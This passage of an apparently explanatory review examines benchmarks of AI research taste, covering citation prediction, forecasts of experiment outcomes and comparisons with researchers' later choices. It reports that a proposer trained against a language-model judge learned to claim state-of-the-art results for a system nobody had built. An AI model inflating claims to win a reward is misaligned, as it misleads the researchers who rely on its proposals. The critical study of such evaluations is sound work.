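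Tong and colleagues tried to rule out simple explanations based on fame and topic. They built 541 pairs in which both papers had the same computer science professor as an author and came from the same subcategory and quarter. In another 245 pairs, the papers' texts were close in meaning. Both Qwen3 models still gained between 8 and 12 points. The models also don't receive authors' names, so fame can't be the whole explanation. Fame and fashion could still have some effect, because two papers by the same professor may have very different co-authors, and two papers on similar topics can differ in how fashionable their methods are.

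### Who judged the proposed ideas

Tong and colleagues next used the trained 4B judge to teach models to propose ideas. Given a highly cited paper from 2025, a model writes eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and an abstract. The judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training then makes the model more likely to write ideas like those that earned higher rewards.

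To test the training, the researchers gave the trained and original versions of each model 200 new papers as starting points for ideas. Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which version had the better idea. The trained 30B model won 81.5% of the comparisons and the trained 4B model won 76.5%.

The three voters, all language models, took no part in the training, so the proposer can't have won only by learning the quirks of one judge. But they had the same prompt and the same task as the judge that assigned the rewards, which was to pick the paper with the higher citation count from a pair. The test therefore measured what the proposer had been trained to do, which was to write abstracts that a language model would predict to be highly cited. No person rated the ideas or carried them out, and Tong and colleagues list the lack of experiments among their limitations.

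To support using the three-model vote, they report that it is 84.4% accurate on SciJudgeBench. That accuracy was measured on real papers, where strong claims in an abstract usually have some work behind them. A proposer under training can learn to make such claims without the work. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a model in a similar way, and one of their examples shows the problem. When asked for an idea on detecting fake faces, the model described a system that reaches state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, though nobody had built it. The evaluation still counted this idea as impactful, but not two less specific ones.

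Kale and colleagues also used three language models to evaluate ideas. GPT-5.1 rated 20% of the trained model's ideas as impactful, GPT-4o 51% and GPT-4.1 82%. All three ranked the trained model above the original, so such ratings may be good enough to show which of two models writes more impressive ideas, but their disagreement makes them little use for measuring how good the ideas are.

Tong and colleagues separated the effect of citation data from the effect of practising against a judge by repeating the 30B proposer's training with the untrained 4B model as the judge. The proposer still won 73.0% of its contests against the original, so most of the improvement over an even split came without any training on citations. The trained judge added 8.5 points, and 12.5 points when the starting papers came from later in 2025. Learning from citations probably made the ideas more attractive to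 the voters, but it is unknown whether it made them better research. The studies by Si and colleagues are a reason for caution, because an apparent advantage vanished once people carried out the ideas.

### Why a similar test came out so differently

Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, also asked models to predict citations, and got nearly the opposite result. They started with 200 papers from the first three months of 2024 that had at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed ways to improve language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. They checked the predictions against each paper's citation velocity, the rate at which it gained citations over its first 15 months.

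A language model first reduced each abstract to a paragraph about the core idea, leaving out the results. A second model compared these paragraphs in pairs, and its choices produced a ranking by Elo, the chess rating system. The second model's score was the correlation between this ranking and the true one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and several weaker models all did about equally badly. Asking explicitly which project would collect citations faster, instead of which to pursue, made no difference.

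| | SciJudgeBench, main test | *TastyBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Pairs from many fields, matched by subcategory and date | 38 papers on one narrow topic |
| What the model reads | Title, abstract and date | Summary of the approach without results |
| Gap within a pair | At least 32 citations and a factor of two | No minimum |
| Reference | Total citations | Citations per month |
| Score | Both-orders accuracy | Correlation between rankings |

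The special training can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on SciJudgeBench without it. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5.1, but even the 30B Qwen3 model scored 69.7% without the special training. The tasks must account for much of the difference.

One reason is that topic is a useful clue in SciJudgeBench. An arXiv subcategory such as machine learning is so broad that a model can often guess that a paper on a busy subject will be cited more than one on a niche problem. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the trained judge correctly preferred a new algorithm for training language models to a method for generating practice instructions. Part of its reasoning was that optimisation algorithms stay relevant for longer, while methods for producing data change often. This kind of reasoning helps much less among 38 papers that all apply reinforcement learning to language models.

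The results in the abstracts are another clue. When Mahajan and colleagues supplied longer summaries that still left the results out, the scores hardly moved. When they supplied the full introduction and methods, which often discuss how the work turned out, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation rose to 0.525. If that is a rank correlation $\rho$ and the two rankings behave like normally distributed variables, it corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of

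$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right) \approx 68\%.$$

This covers close pairs as well as lopsided ones, so it is a respectable score. SciJudgeBench leaves the close pairs out.

The small sample also limits what can be concluded from the poor results. With 38 papers, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, so models with modest ability could appear to have none. Mahajan and colleagues conclude only that leading models lack superhuman research taste. They had no human score for comparison, and they suspect that citation velocity may partly measure access to computing power or the authors' prestige.

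Kale and colleagues ran a much larger test in which models judged papers without seeing their results. They used a language model to extract the goal and central idea of about 100,000 computer science papers, and sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. On about 7,500 test papers, GPT-5 chose the right class 27.7% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true classes, so it could partly rank the papers but usually put them in the wrong class. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters chose the right class 20.7% of the time before training and 48.0% after training, when its rank correlation was 0.76.

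So training helps a great deal even when the results are hidden. Kale and colleagues criticise Tong and colleagues for pairing papers that pursue different goals, because a model can then rely on topic popularity or on the wording of results in the abstract. The objection about popularity also applies to Kale and colleagues' own test. Each goal in their data comes with only one idea, so a model could do well by recognising which goals are popular. A stricter test would give the model two rival approaches to the same problem and have it predict which one other researchers went on to use.

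### What models remember about papers

A model could also predict citations partly by remembering which papers people talk about. To measure how strong this signal is, Shen and colleagues gave 17 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about the title, authors, method and venue of each of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. A model's memory score for a paper was essentially the share of questions it got right.

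The median memory score across the models had a rank correlation of 0.15 with later citations, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 55% by the formula above. Questions about authors were the most informative, which fits the idea that models remember famous people's papers better. Age may also explain part of the correlation, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and to enter training data. The correlation was only 0.06 among papers from 2023, which made up three-quarters of the sample. It was 0.19 for 2024, but there were only 134 papers from that year, and the difference could be due to chance.

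The signal did not grow steadily with the number of parameters:

| Parameters | Models | Average correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 billion | 6 | 0.09 |
| 4 to 10 billion | 6 | 0.11 |
| 10 to 30 billion | 2 | 0.03 |
| Over 30 billion | 3 | 0.09 |

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had the highest correlation (0.18), and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better. Shen and colleagues suggest that a small model can memorize only the most discussed papers, so its recall of a paper is a useful sign that the paper was widely discussed. A simpler explanation for some of the pattern is that models differ in how often they answer. Two of the Qwen2.5 models, including the one with 32 billion parameters, refused more than 97% of the questions, so the test could barely measure what they had memorized.

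Memory of this kind is too weak to explain scores of around 80% on SciJudgeBench. But questions about titles and authors miss some kinds of contamination, such as training on later work that builds on a paper. This could have raised GPT-5.4's score on the main test, where the papers date from 2024 or earlier. Tong and colleagues do not report a GPT-5.4 score on the papers from 2025.

### What a high score means for choosing research

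A model that does well on SciJudgeBench can forecast how other researchers will receive a finished paper, which is useful for deciding what to read and probably involves some understanding of which contributions people build on. But research directions have to be judged before the results are known, and an abstract usually exists because a project produced something worth reporting. Failed projects rarely become papers, so a model is not trained to recognise them. In the tests that hid the results, models without special training did much worse.

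The gains from training are also specific to the target. Zhu and colleagues built 215,928 pairs using seven measures, including citations, awards, patents, media attention and downloads of software models. After training on all of them, a model with 4 billion parameters did better on average than one with 30 billion parameters without this training. Tong and colleagues also found that their trained 4B model beat the untrained 30B one. Small models can apparently learn to predict several kinds of recognition from enough examples, so training data matters at least as much as size for these scores. Success at predicting citations is therefore not evidence that citations were the right target.

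The biomedical team with money for one more project could use a citation judge to help estimate which of the two papers would have more readers if both projects succeeded. But the team also needs to know which project is more likely to succeed, and citation counts of published papers contain very little information about that.

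## Tests against the results of experiments

Several groups have used experimental results to test whether models can tell which of two untested ideas is more likely to succeed. They give a model a goal and two ideas for reaching it, hide the results, and ask which idea performed better. For example, the goal might be to get past a chatbot's safeguards as often as possible, and the ideas might be two methods of doing so. Researchers have already run both methods and counted the successes, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

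### Training GPT-4.1 to predict results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected ideas and results from papers at AI conferences. They paired two ideas only if the same paper had compared them, because different papers often use different settings. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. Students then checked the test pairs against the original papers in four rounds, during which the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The final dataset has 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 for training. Each test pair includes at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended.

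Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, did about as well or slightly better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, but under their both-orders scoring, the score for guessing depends on how consistent the model is. A model that guesses at random, but picks the same idea in both orders on a share $c$ of the pairs, scores $c/2$, so it reaches 50% only if it never changes its answer. A score of 52% could therefore mean no judgement at all, or fairly good judgement combined with strong position bias.

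Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task, raised GPT-4.1's score to 77%. Before training, its average accuracy over the two orders was between 52%, if none of its failures came from answers that changed with the order, and 76%, if all of them did. By the same reasoning, its average after training was between 77% and 88.5%. Training therefore improved the model's average accuracy by between 1 and about 37 percentage points.

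The same 6,000 pairs helped the older GPT-3.5 Turbo much less, raising its score from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited both from better reasoning and from newer knowledge, since GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021. They also trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only the examples that led to a right answer. That version scored 48%, so the model learned to predict results only when it was trained without the written reasoning.

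Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, judged the same pairs as the system. Five researchers judged each of the 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The scoring favoured the researchers, who had to be right only once, while the system had to be right with each pair presented in both orders. But with only 45 pairs, a lead of seven is weak evidence that the system is better.

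The researchers also disagreed a great deal. On average they sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, but each person's own vote counts towards that majority, so five people tossing coins would side with it 69% of the time. The experts therefore had little shared intuition about these pairs for a model to match or beat.

Wen and colleagues also tried to rule out contamination by testing their system on 33 pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea with a standard method. The system got 21 right (63.6%), which could be luck. Always choosing the standard method could also score that well if most of the new ideas failed.

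### Expert ratings before and after the experiments

Those unpublished ideas came from Si and colleagues, who had experts rate ideas before and after other researchers tried them. In their first study, from 2024, NLP researchers and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Other researchers rated the ideas without knowing their source. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a second study, in which 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within topics they knew. The AI agent had written 24 of these ideas and people the other 19. Each project took about 100 hours and ended in a short paper, which reviewers again scored without knowing the source of the idea.

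| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On every measure, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the experiments and lower afterwards, although the later differences could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' did, especially on effectiveness, where the AI ideas fell by 1.9 points and the human ideas by less than 0.1.

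Reviewers of the untested ideas often assumed that the method would work, and they overlooked practical problems. One AI idea scored high on excitement, and a major reason was its plan to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers also replaced the human studies in five other AI ideas, but excluding all six ideas did not change the overall result. Poor execution is also unlikely to explain the result, because reviewers rated the code equally well in both groups and found that the projects followed the original plans about equally closely.

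These results show a problem with expert preferences that the filters in TASTE can't solve. If experts' errors are random, a tester can reduce them by averaging more ratings or keeping only the confident ones. But these reviewers' errors mostly went in one direction. As a group they overrated the AI ideas, so more reviewers of the same kind would have produced the same mistake with greater precision. A model trained to imitate the first set of ratings would probably learn to overrate such ideas too.

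Within each group, ratings given before the experiments also did poorly at predicting ratings given afterward. The correlation between the two sets of effectiveness scores was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. But with only about 20 ideas in each group, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so the true correlations may be higher. The later scores are also opinions, but of people who had seen the results.

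### A small trained model against GPT-5

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested whether a model much smaller than GPT-4.1 could learn to predict results. The researchers paired methods from the same public leaderboard, which ranks methods by their scores on a benchmark. A language model wrote a description of each method without its results. The researchers set each pair's difficulty by dividing the gap between the two scores by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of all scores on that leaderboard. Gaps of about $1\sigma$ are hard, $2\sigma$ medium and $3\sigma$ easy. The main test uses 869 of the 11,488 pairs.

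The paper reports scores for two 8-billion-parameter models without fine-tuning. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 30%, the figure given in the abstract. Qwen3 scored 20.1% when it answered at once and 25.3% when it reasoned first. These are all both-orders scores, so they are close to what independent guessing would give. Qwen3 scored 77.1% after fine-tuning, which is the paper's headline result, so the proper baseline for that result is 20.1%.

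| Model | Main test | Newer papers outside NLP | Test pairs of Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained, answers at once | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3, untrained, reasons first | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3, trained to answer at once | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

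On the main test, the small trained model beat GPT-5 by 16 points, but the test closely resembles the training data. Mule and colleagues kept the individual test ideas out of the training set, but they split ideas between training and testing within each leaderboard and period, so the model had already seen other methods compared on the same benchmarks in the same years. It could learn from those comparisons which kinds of method tend to win on a particular leaderboard, while GPT-5 had no such examples.

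The second test contains 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, taken from papers published in 2024 or later. It serves as both the time-split test and the cross-domain test, so it can't separate the effect of newer ideas from that of unfamiliar fields. The trained model no longer beat GPT-5 on these pairs. A version trained to reason first scored 3 points higher than GPT-5, a difference of about 22 pairs.

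Neither trained version did well in absolute terms. On the main test, the trained Qwen3 models generally picked the same idea in both orders on more than 85% of pairs. If they were equally consistent on this test, random picks would have scored about 43%, so scores of 46% or 49% would show very little judgement.

The third test is better evidence that the training taught something general, because Wen and colleagues built its pairs from different sources and none of the ideas appeared in Mule and colleagues' training data. The best of the trained Qwen3 models scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, which scored about 51%, but the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had reached 77%. The Qwen3 version trained to reason first scored only about 4 points lower on these pairs than on the main test, while the version trained to answer at once scored about 14 points lower.

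### Predictions by newer models without special training

The weak scores of untrained models in 2025 are a poor guide to the newest systems. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose changes to programs for eight small machine learning tasks, then ran each change once. Half of the requests were for improvements and half for plausible changes that would make the program worse. For each of the 269 usable changes, the researchers gave five leading models the program, its current score and the proposed change, and asked each model to predict the new score.

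Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning that its predictions and the results shared about half of their variation. Fable 5.1 reached 0.41, GPT-6 Astra 0.38, GLM-5.3 0.18 and Kimi K3 0.13. If predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r = \sqrt{R^2}$, an idea predicted to be $z$ standard deviations above average will on average turn out to be $rz$ standard deviations above it. Picking the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would therefore give about 70% of the gain from picking the best one, compared with about 36% for Kimi K3.

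In one task, a program had to predict whether strangers would grant an online request for free pizza. A proposed change added a column showing whether the giver's username was known, which nearly reveals the answer because only a granted request has a giver. Opus 5.5 predicted the large improvement in the program's score almost exactly, while Kimi K3 predicted that it would fall. Noticing this takes a good understanding of data, but it is very different from choosing a research programme.

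The models correctly predicted whether a change would help or harm results 69% to 82% of the time. They may have done this partly by recognizing which changes another model had meant to be harmful. Based on how often the proposed changes had their intended effect, someone who knew only whether each one was meant to help or harm could have been right up to about 74% of the time.

Extra test-time compute helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, $R^2$ rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but it hardly changed for the two weaker models. GPT-5's score on the leaderboard pairs also rose a little with more reasoning, from 57.7% to 61.1%. Longer reasoning seems to help modestly when a model already knows enough about the subject.

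Pairs of complete programs are harder to judge. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked the better of two programs in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons, and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%. Always picking the more complex program was correct in 50.8%.

Researchers also make predictions after an experiment has begun, when they decide whether to let it continue. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 20% of a training run's record, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last known value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 scored by a curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment. On the noisy curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model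 scored 0.43, and the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13. About a third of the strongest model's lead on the noisy curves came from reading about the experiment. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

Zhao and colleagues also tested knowledge of training more directly, by showing models two curves and two groups of settings and asking which settings had produced which curve. Three of nine models did no better than chance, while the five strongest were right more than 80% of the time. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of newer training methods.

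### Forecasts in other sciences

The clearest comparison of model sizes comes from neuroscience. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, introduced BrainBench, which includes 200 journal abstracts that experts rewrote to change the main result. The rewritten version might report an increase where the real study found a decrease. Human experts picked the version they believed was real. For the models, Luo and colleagues calculated perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

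$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the earlier ones, and $t$ is the length of the text. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Since the model processed each version separately, position bias could not affect the result.

On this test, the models averaged 81.4% and the experts 63.4%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, but smaller models did worse. Training a 7-billion-parameter model further on neuroscience papers raised its score by 3 percentage points.

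BrainBench measures whether a model can recognise a likely result, which is only part of judging whether an experiment is worth doing. Models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have used the description of the study as well. However, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. Statistical links between the methods and results in published papers seem to be enough for a high score, so a high score doesn't show that a model reasoned about the brain as a scientist would.

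A different format produced much lower scores in *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Its 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology asked for a multiple-choice answer, a number or a written prediction. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which of their predictions were reliable. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. A research team could act on the experts' confident forecasts and run experiments for the rest, but it would not know which of the models' forecasts to use.

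*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 economics experiments. Its system was less accurate on experiments about subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on people's responses in past experiments. On studies it had not seen, the model's predictions matched the distribution of human responses 26% better than before this training and 13% better than GPT-4o's.

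### Judgement or regularities of the data

Small models with special training often match or beat much larger ones without it, both in these tests and in those based on citations. The small models may have learned to judge research, or they may have learned regularities of one dataset, such as which methods usually win on its leaderboards. These explanations overlap, because a researcher's intuition also draws on patterns in past results. In practice, it matters whether the patterns still hold for new kinds of problem.

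The small model's lead over GPT-5 disappeared on newer papers in other fields, which is the best evidence for the second explanation. The written reasoning of the version that transferred best also became superficial during training. That version often preferred an idea for being "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods tend to score higher on leaderboards, so favouring them can raise a model's score on both groups' pairs without helping a team choose between two equally new ideas.

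Wen and colleagues checked their own system for shortcuts using 289 features suggested by a language model, such as whether an idea was more specialised or more mathematical. Average accuracy was 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. The system therefore relies on some of these features, but it can often pick the winner even when the losing idea has more of the feature.

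The difference between starting models is evidence against very simple shortcuts. Llama 3.1 is as large as the Qwen3 model and received the same training to answer immediately, but it scored 56.5% on the leaderboard pairs, while Qwen3 scored 77.1%. GPT-3.5 also gained much less than GPT-4.1 from identical examples. An obvious clue, such as description length, should have helped all of these models. The training probably draws on knowledge that some models already have, although a better model may also be better at finding subtle patterns.

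A direct check is to compare the trained model with simple rules that copy from its training data. *MLE-World* (2026) does this for a model that predicts what happens when a machine learning program runs. General statistics about each task predicted many of the scores, but copying the record of a similar program rarely gave the right cause of a crash, because changing one line can cause a different error. The trained model did better than the copying rules, so it had learned something about how programs behave. The leaderboard test needs a similar comparison with a rule that picks whichever type of method has usually won on that benchmark.

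The small 9-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained on past runs matched the best language model on smooth curves, where a curve-fitting program with no knowledge of the experiment does nearly as well, but not on noisy ones. This result and the poor transfer to new fields suggest that specialized training mostly teaches models the patterns in familiar problems. Some of those patterns are real knowledge about what works, since otherwise the small Qwen3 model would be unlikely to have done so well on pairs that another group had collected.

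Comparing a small trained model with a large untrained one doesn't show that size is unimportant, because the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Isolating the effect of size would require training several sizes of one model family on the same pairs of ideas, then testing them on a field that none of them had seen in training.

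## Tests against the directions that researchers chose

Nobody can score a research direction by its results until somebody has pursued it, and teams rarely pursue the directions they turned down. Some tests therefore compare models' judgements with researchers' choices. Trehan and Chopra use the next steps that authors recommended in their papers, and *IdeaTaste* uses the papers that research communities later published. Both are easy to collect, whereas TASTE needed experts to rate proposals and Anthropic's test of next steps needs a judge who knows how the work turned out.

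A high score on such a test shows that a model's answers match researchers' choices, which is only indirect evidence of good judgement. Researchers usually know their field well, so their choices are some evidence of what is promising. But they also choose for practical reasons, and a direction that nobody took might have been the best one. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) separates rating an idea's quality from checking whether a model can recover a later paper, because recovery rewards agreement with the one outcome that happened. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) scores forecasts against later papers and treats the result as a measure of what researchers did, not of scientific value.

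### Choosing between two next steps

Trehan and Chopra started with 41 machine learning papers, mostly from established research groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted each paper's goal, main results and recommendations for future work, and reworded the recommendations in a uniform style so that phrasing would not reveal the authors' choice. Trehan and Chopra then paired each recommendation with an alternative of about the same length from one of the five most similar papers. Sonnet 4.5 checked that the alternative was plausible and different from the authors' own plans. This left 80 pairs from 19 papers.

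Researchers also recommended the rival direction, though for another project, so Trehan and Chopra report agreement with the authors instead of accuracy. Eight models judged each pair in both orders, and the last column below averages the two results.

| Model | Authors' option in both orders | Rival in both orders | Choice changed with order | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76.3% |
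| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 63.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Independent guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

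Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a larger and a smaller model in the table, and the larger one more often agreed with the authors in both orders. The leads are small, at four pairs for Google and Anthropic and six for OpenAI. If size made no difference, all three leads would still favour the larger model about one time in eight. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have the same average agreement, so Opus's lead comes entirely from answering more consistently. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B differ in training as well as size. These comparisons are weak evidence that larger models choose more like researchers.

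Always picking the option closer in meaning to the project description would have beaten all eight models. Software can measure this closeness by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The authors' recommendation is usually closer because it grew out of the project described, while the rival grew out of a different one. It was closer in 64 of the 80 pairs, so this rule would agree with the authors 80% of the time, whichever option came first, without considering whether the work was worth doing.

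Trehan and Chopra don't consider similarity a reliable guide, because the difference between the two options is small on average and varies a lot. But the rule's score shows that a future model could do better on this test just by recognising which recommendation belongs to which project. The current models seem to do little of this, since they stably preferred the rival in 25% of cases where the authors' option was closer to the description and in 30% where the rival was closer.

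### When models and authors disagree

The models often disagreed with the authors about the same pairs. At least four of the eight models stably preferred the rival in 24 pairs, compared with about 11 expected if each model had disagreed independently at the average rate. In three of the 24, all eight models preferred the rival. The models may share a bias, perhaps from similar training data, or some of the rivals may be better ideas. Running both projects for a few of these pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

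One disagreement was about a scientific assistant made up of several AI agents, which sends each request to the right agent 90% of the time. The paper recommends better software for coordinating the agents. Opus 4.5 preferred to make the system more reliable on long tasks first, because a task with ten steps would succeed only about 35% of the time if each step had a 90% chance of success. This argument is sensible, and nothing in the paper shows that it is wrong.

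Trehan and Chopra asked seven of the models which direction the original authors would choose, for every pair on which the model had stably preferred the rival. The models kept the rival in 73% of cases and switched to the authors' option in both presentation orders in only 7%. GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 4.5 switched in 8 of 45 cases, compared with 1 of 46 for GPT-OSS-120B and Haiku 4.5. Larger models may be better at distinguishing their own preferences from the authors'. If so, asking for a model's own preference understates how well the larger models can predict researchers' choices.

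Trehan and Chopra also ran a pilot with ten people, who gave 95 usable answers on 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' option 61.1% of the time. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so their score should be compared with the models' average agreement, which ranged from 55.0% to 76.3%. This comparison doesn't show that most models predict researchers' choices better than people do, because the people judged fewer pairs, their score has a standard error of at least five percentage points, and six of the ten had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. On 8 of the 23 pairs, most of the people who answered also preferred the rival option.

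### Comparing proposals with a year of papers

In IdeaTaste, AI agents propose research directions instead of choosing among them. Shanshan Zhong of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues collected the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. The agents could search this fixed collection before writing a research proposal. The benchmark compares the proposals with the papers that each field produced between January and August 2026, which range from 1,136 papers in automated research to 5,188 in machine learning systems.

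The agents ran on six language models, and each model wrote 300 proposals per field in each of four set-ups. The agents received no direction, an assigned topic, a list of the field's popular tasks and methods, or both an assigned topic and access to earlier agents' proposals. Including the follow-up tests, the agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals.

Zhong and colleagues measure citation matching by the proportion of cited sources that two documents share. If a proposal and a 2026 paper each cite four papers from the library and have two in common, they cite six different papers between them, so their overlap is 33%. The researchers find the 2026 paper with the most overlap for each proposal and average these overlaps to get $a$. They then find the closest proposal for each 2026 paper and average those overlaps to get $b$. The score is $2ab/(a+b)$, which stays low if either is low. A population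 of agents that all cite the sources of one popular paper would have a high $a$ but a low $b$, because most of the field's papers would have no proposal close to them.

Idea matching compares the content of proposals with that of 2026 papers. A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each paper, software retrieves the five proposals with the most similar text, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna checks which headings agree with the paper's. A heading counts as matched if at least one of the five proposals agrees with the paper under that heading.

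One example compares AI proposals with the 2026 paper *ReMoE* on problem, motivation, approach and plan. The paper is about models that contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. On a device with little memory, fetching experts from storage is slow. *ReMoE* retrains the component that selects experts so that it favours recently used ones. One AI proposal predicts which experts will be needed from the topic of the user's request and loads them in advance. It matches the paper on problem and motivation, but not on approach or plan. Another proposal also retrains the selecting component, and it matches on all four.

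A match on a heading counts for more when such matches are rare. If a fraction $p$ of the 2026 papers match another 2026 paper on a heading, that heading has weight $-\log_2 p$. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers match another on problem (a weight of about 1.8), 43% on motivation (1.2), 4% on approach (4.6) and 7% on plan (3.8). The type of contribution has almost no weight because nearly all papers share it with another. A proposal that gets only the problem and motivation right therefore covers about 27% of the paper's idea.

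### Results

The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when the test compares them with one another. The agents averaged 26% of that level on citation matching and 18% on idea matching, and no population reached half of it on either measure. But even the papers averaged only 12.3% on idea matching, compared with about 2.2% for the agents.

Writing more proposals helped little. For two models, Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals from 300 to match the number of papers in each field, up to 17 times as many, and both scores rose slowly before levelling off. A likely reason is that the agents repeat themselves. Without an assigned direction, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals scored between 13% and 19% on a measure of how much they differ from one another, compared with 84% to 88% for the papers.

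The two older models, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, matched ideas better than the four newer ones, reaching 26% of the human level compared with 14%. Contamination would have had the opposite effect, since only the newer models could have seen papers from 2026 in training. Relative to the human level, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data end in March 2026, also did about equally well on papers from before and after that date.

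Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find a community's directions but struggle to turn them into concrete approaches. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research. With assigned topics and access to earlier proposals, its agents covered about 95% of the community's use of task labels and 91% of its use of method labels, but only half of its combinations of task and method labels, and they matched almost none of its research plans. Llama 4 Scout provides weaker evidence because its approaches were not clearly worse than its choice of problems. It reached roughly a third of the human level on problems, motivations, approaches and plans alike.

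### Whether low matching shows weak taste

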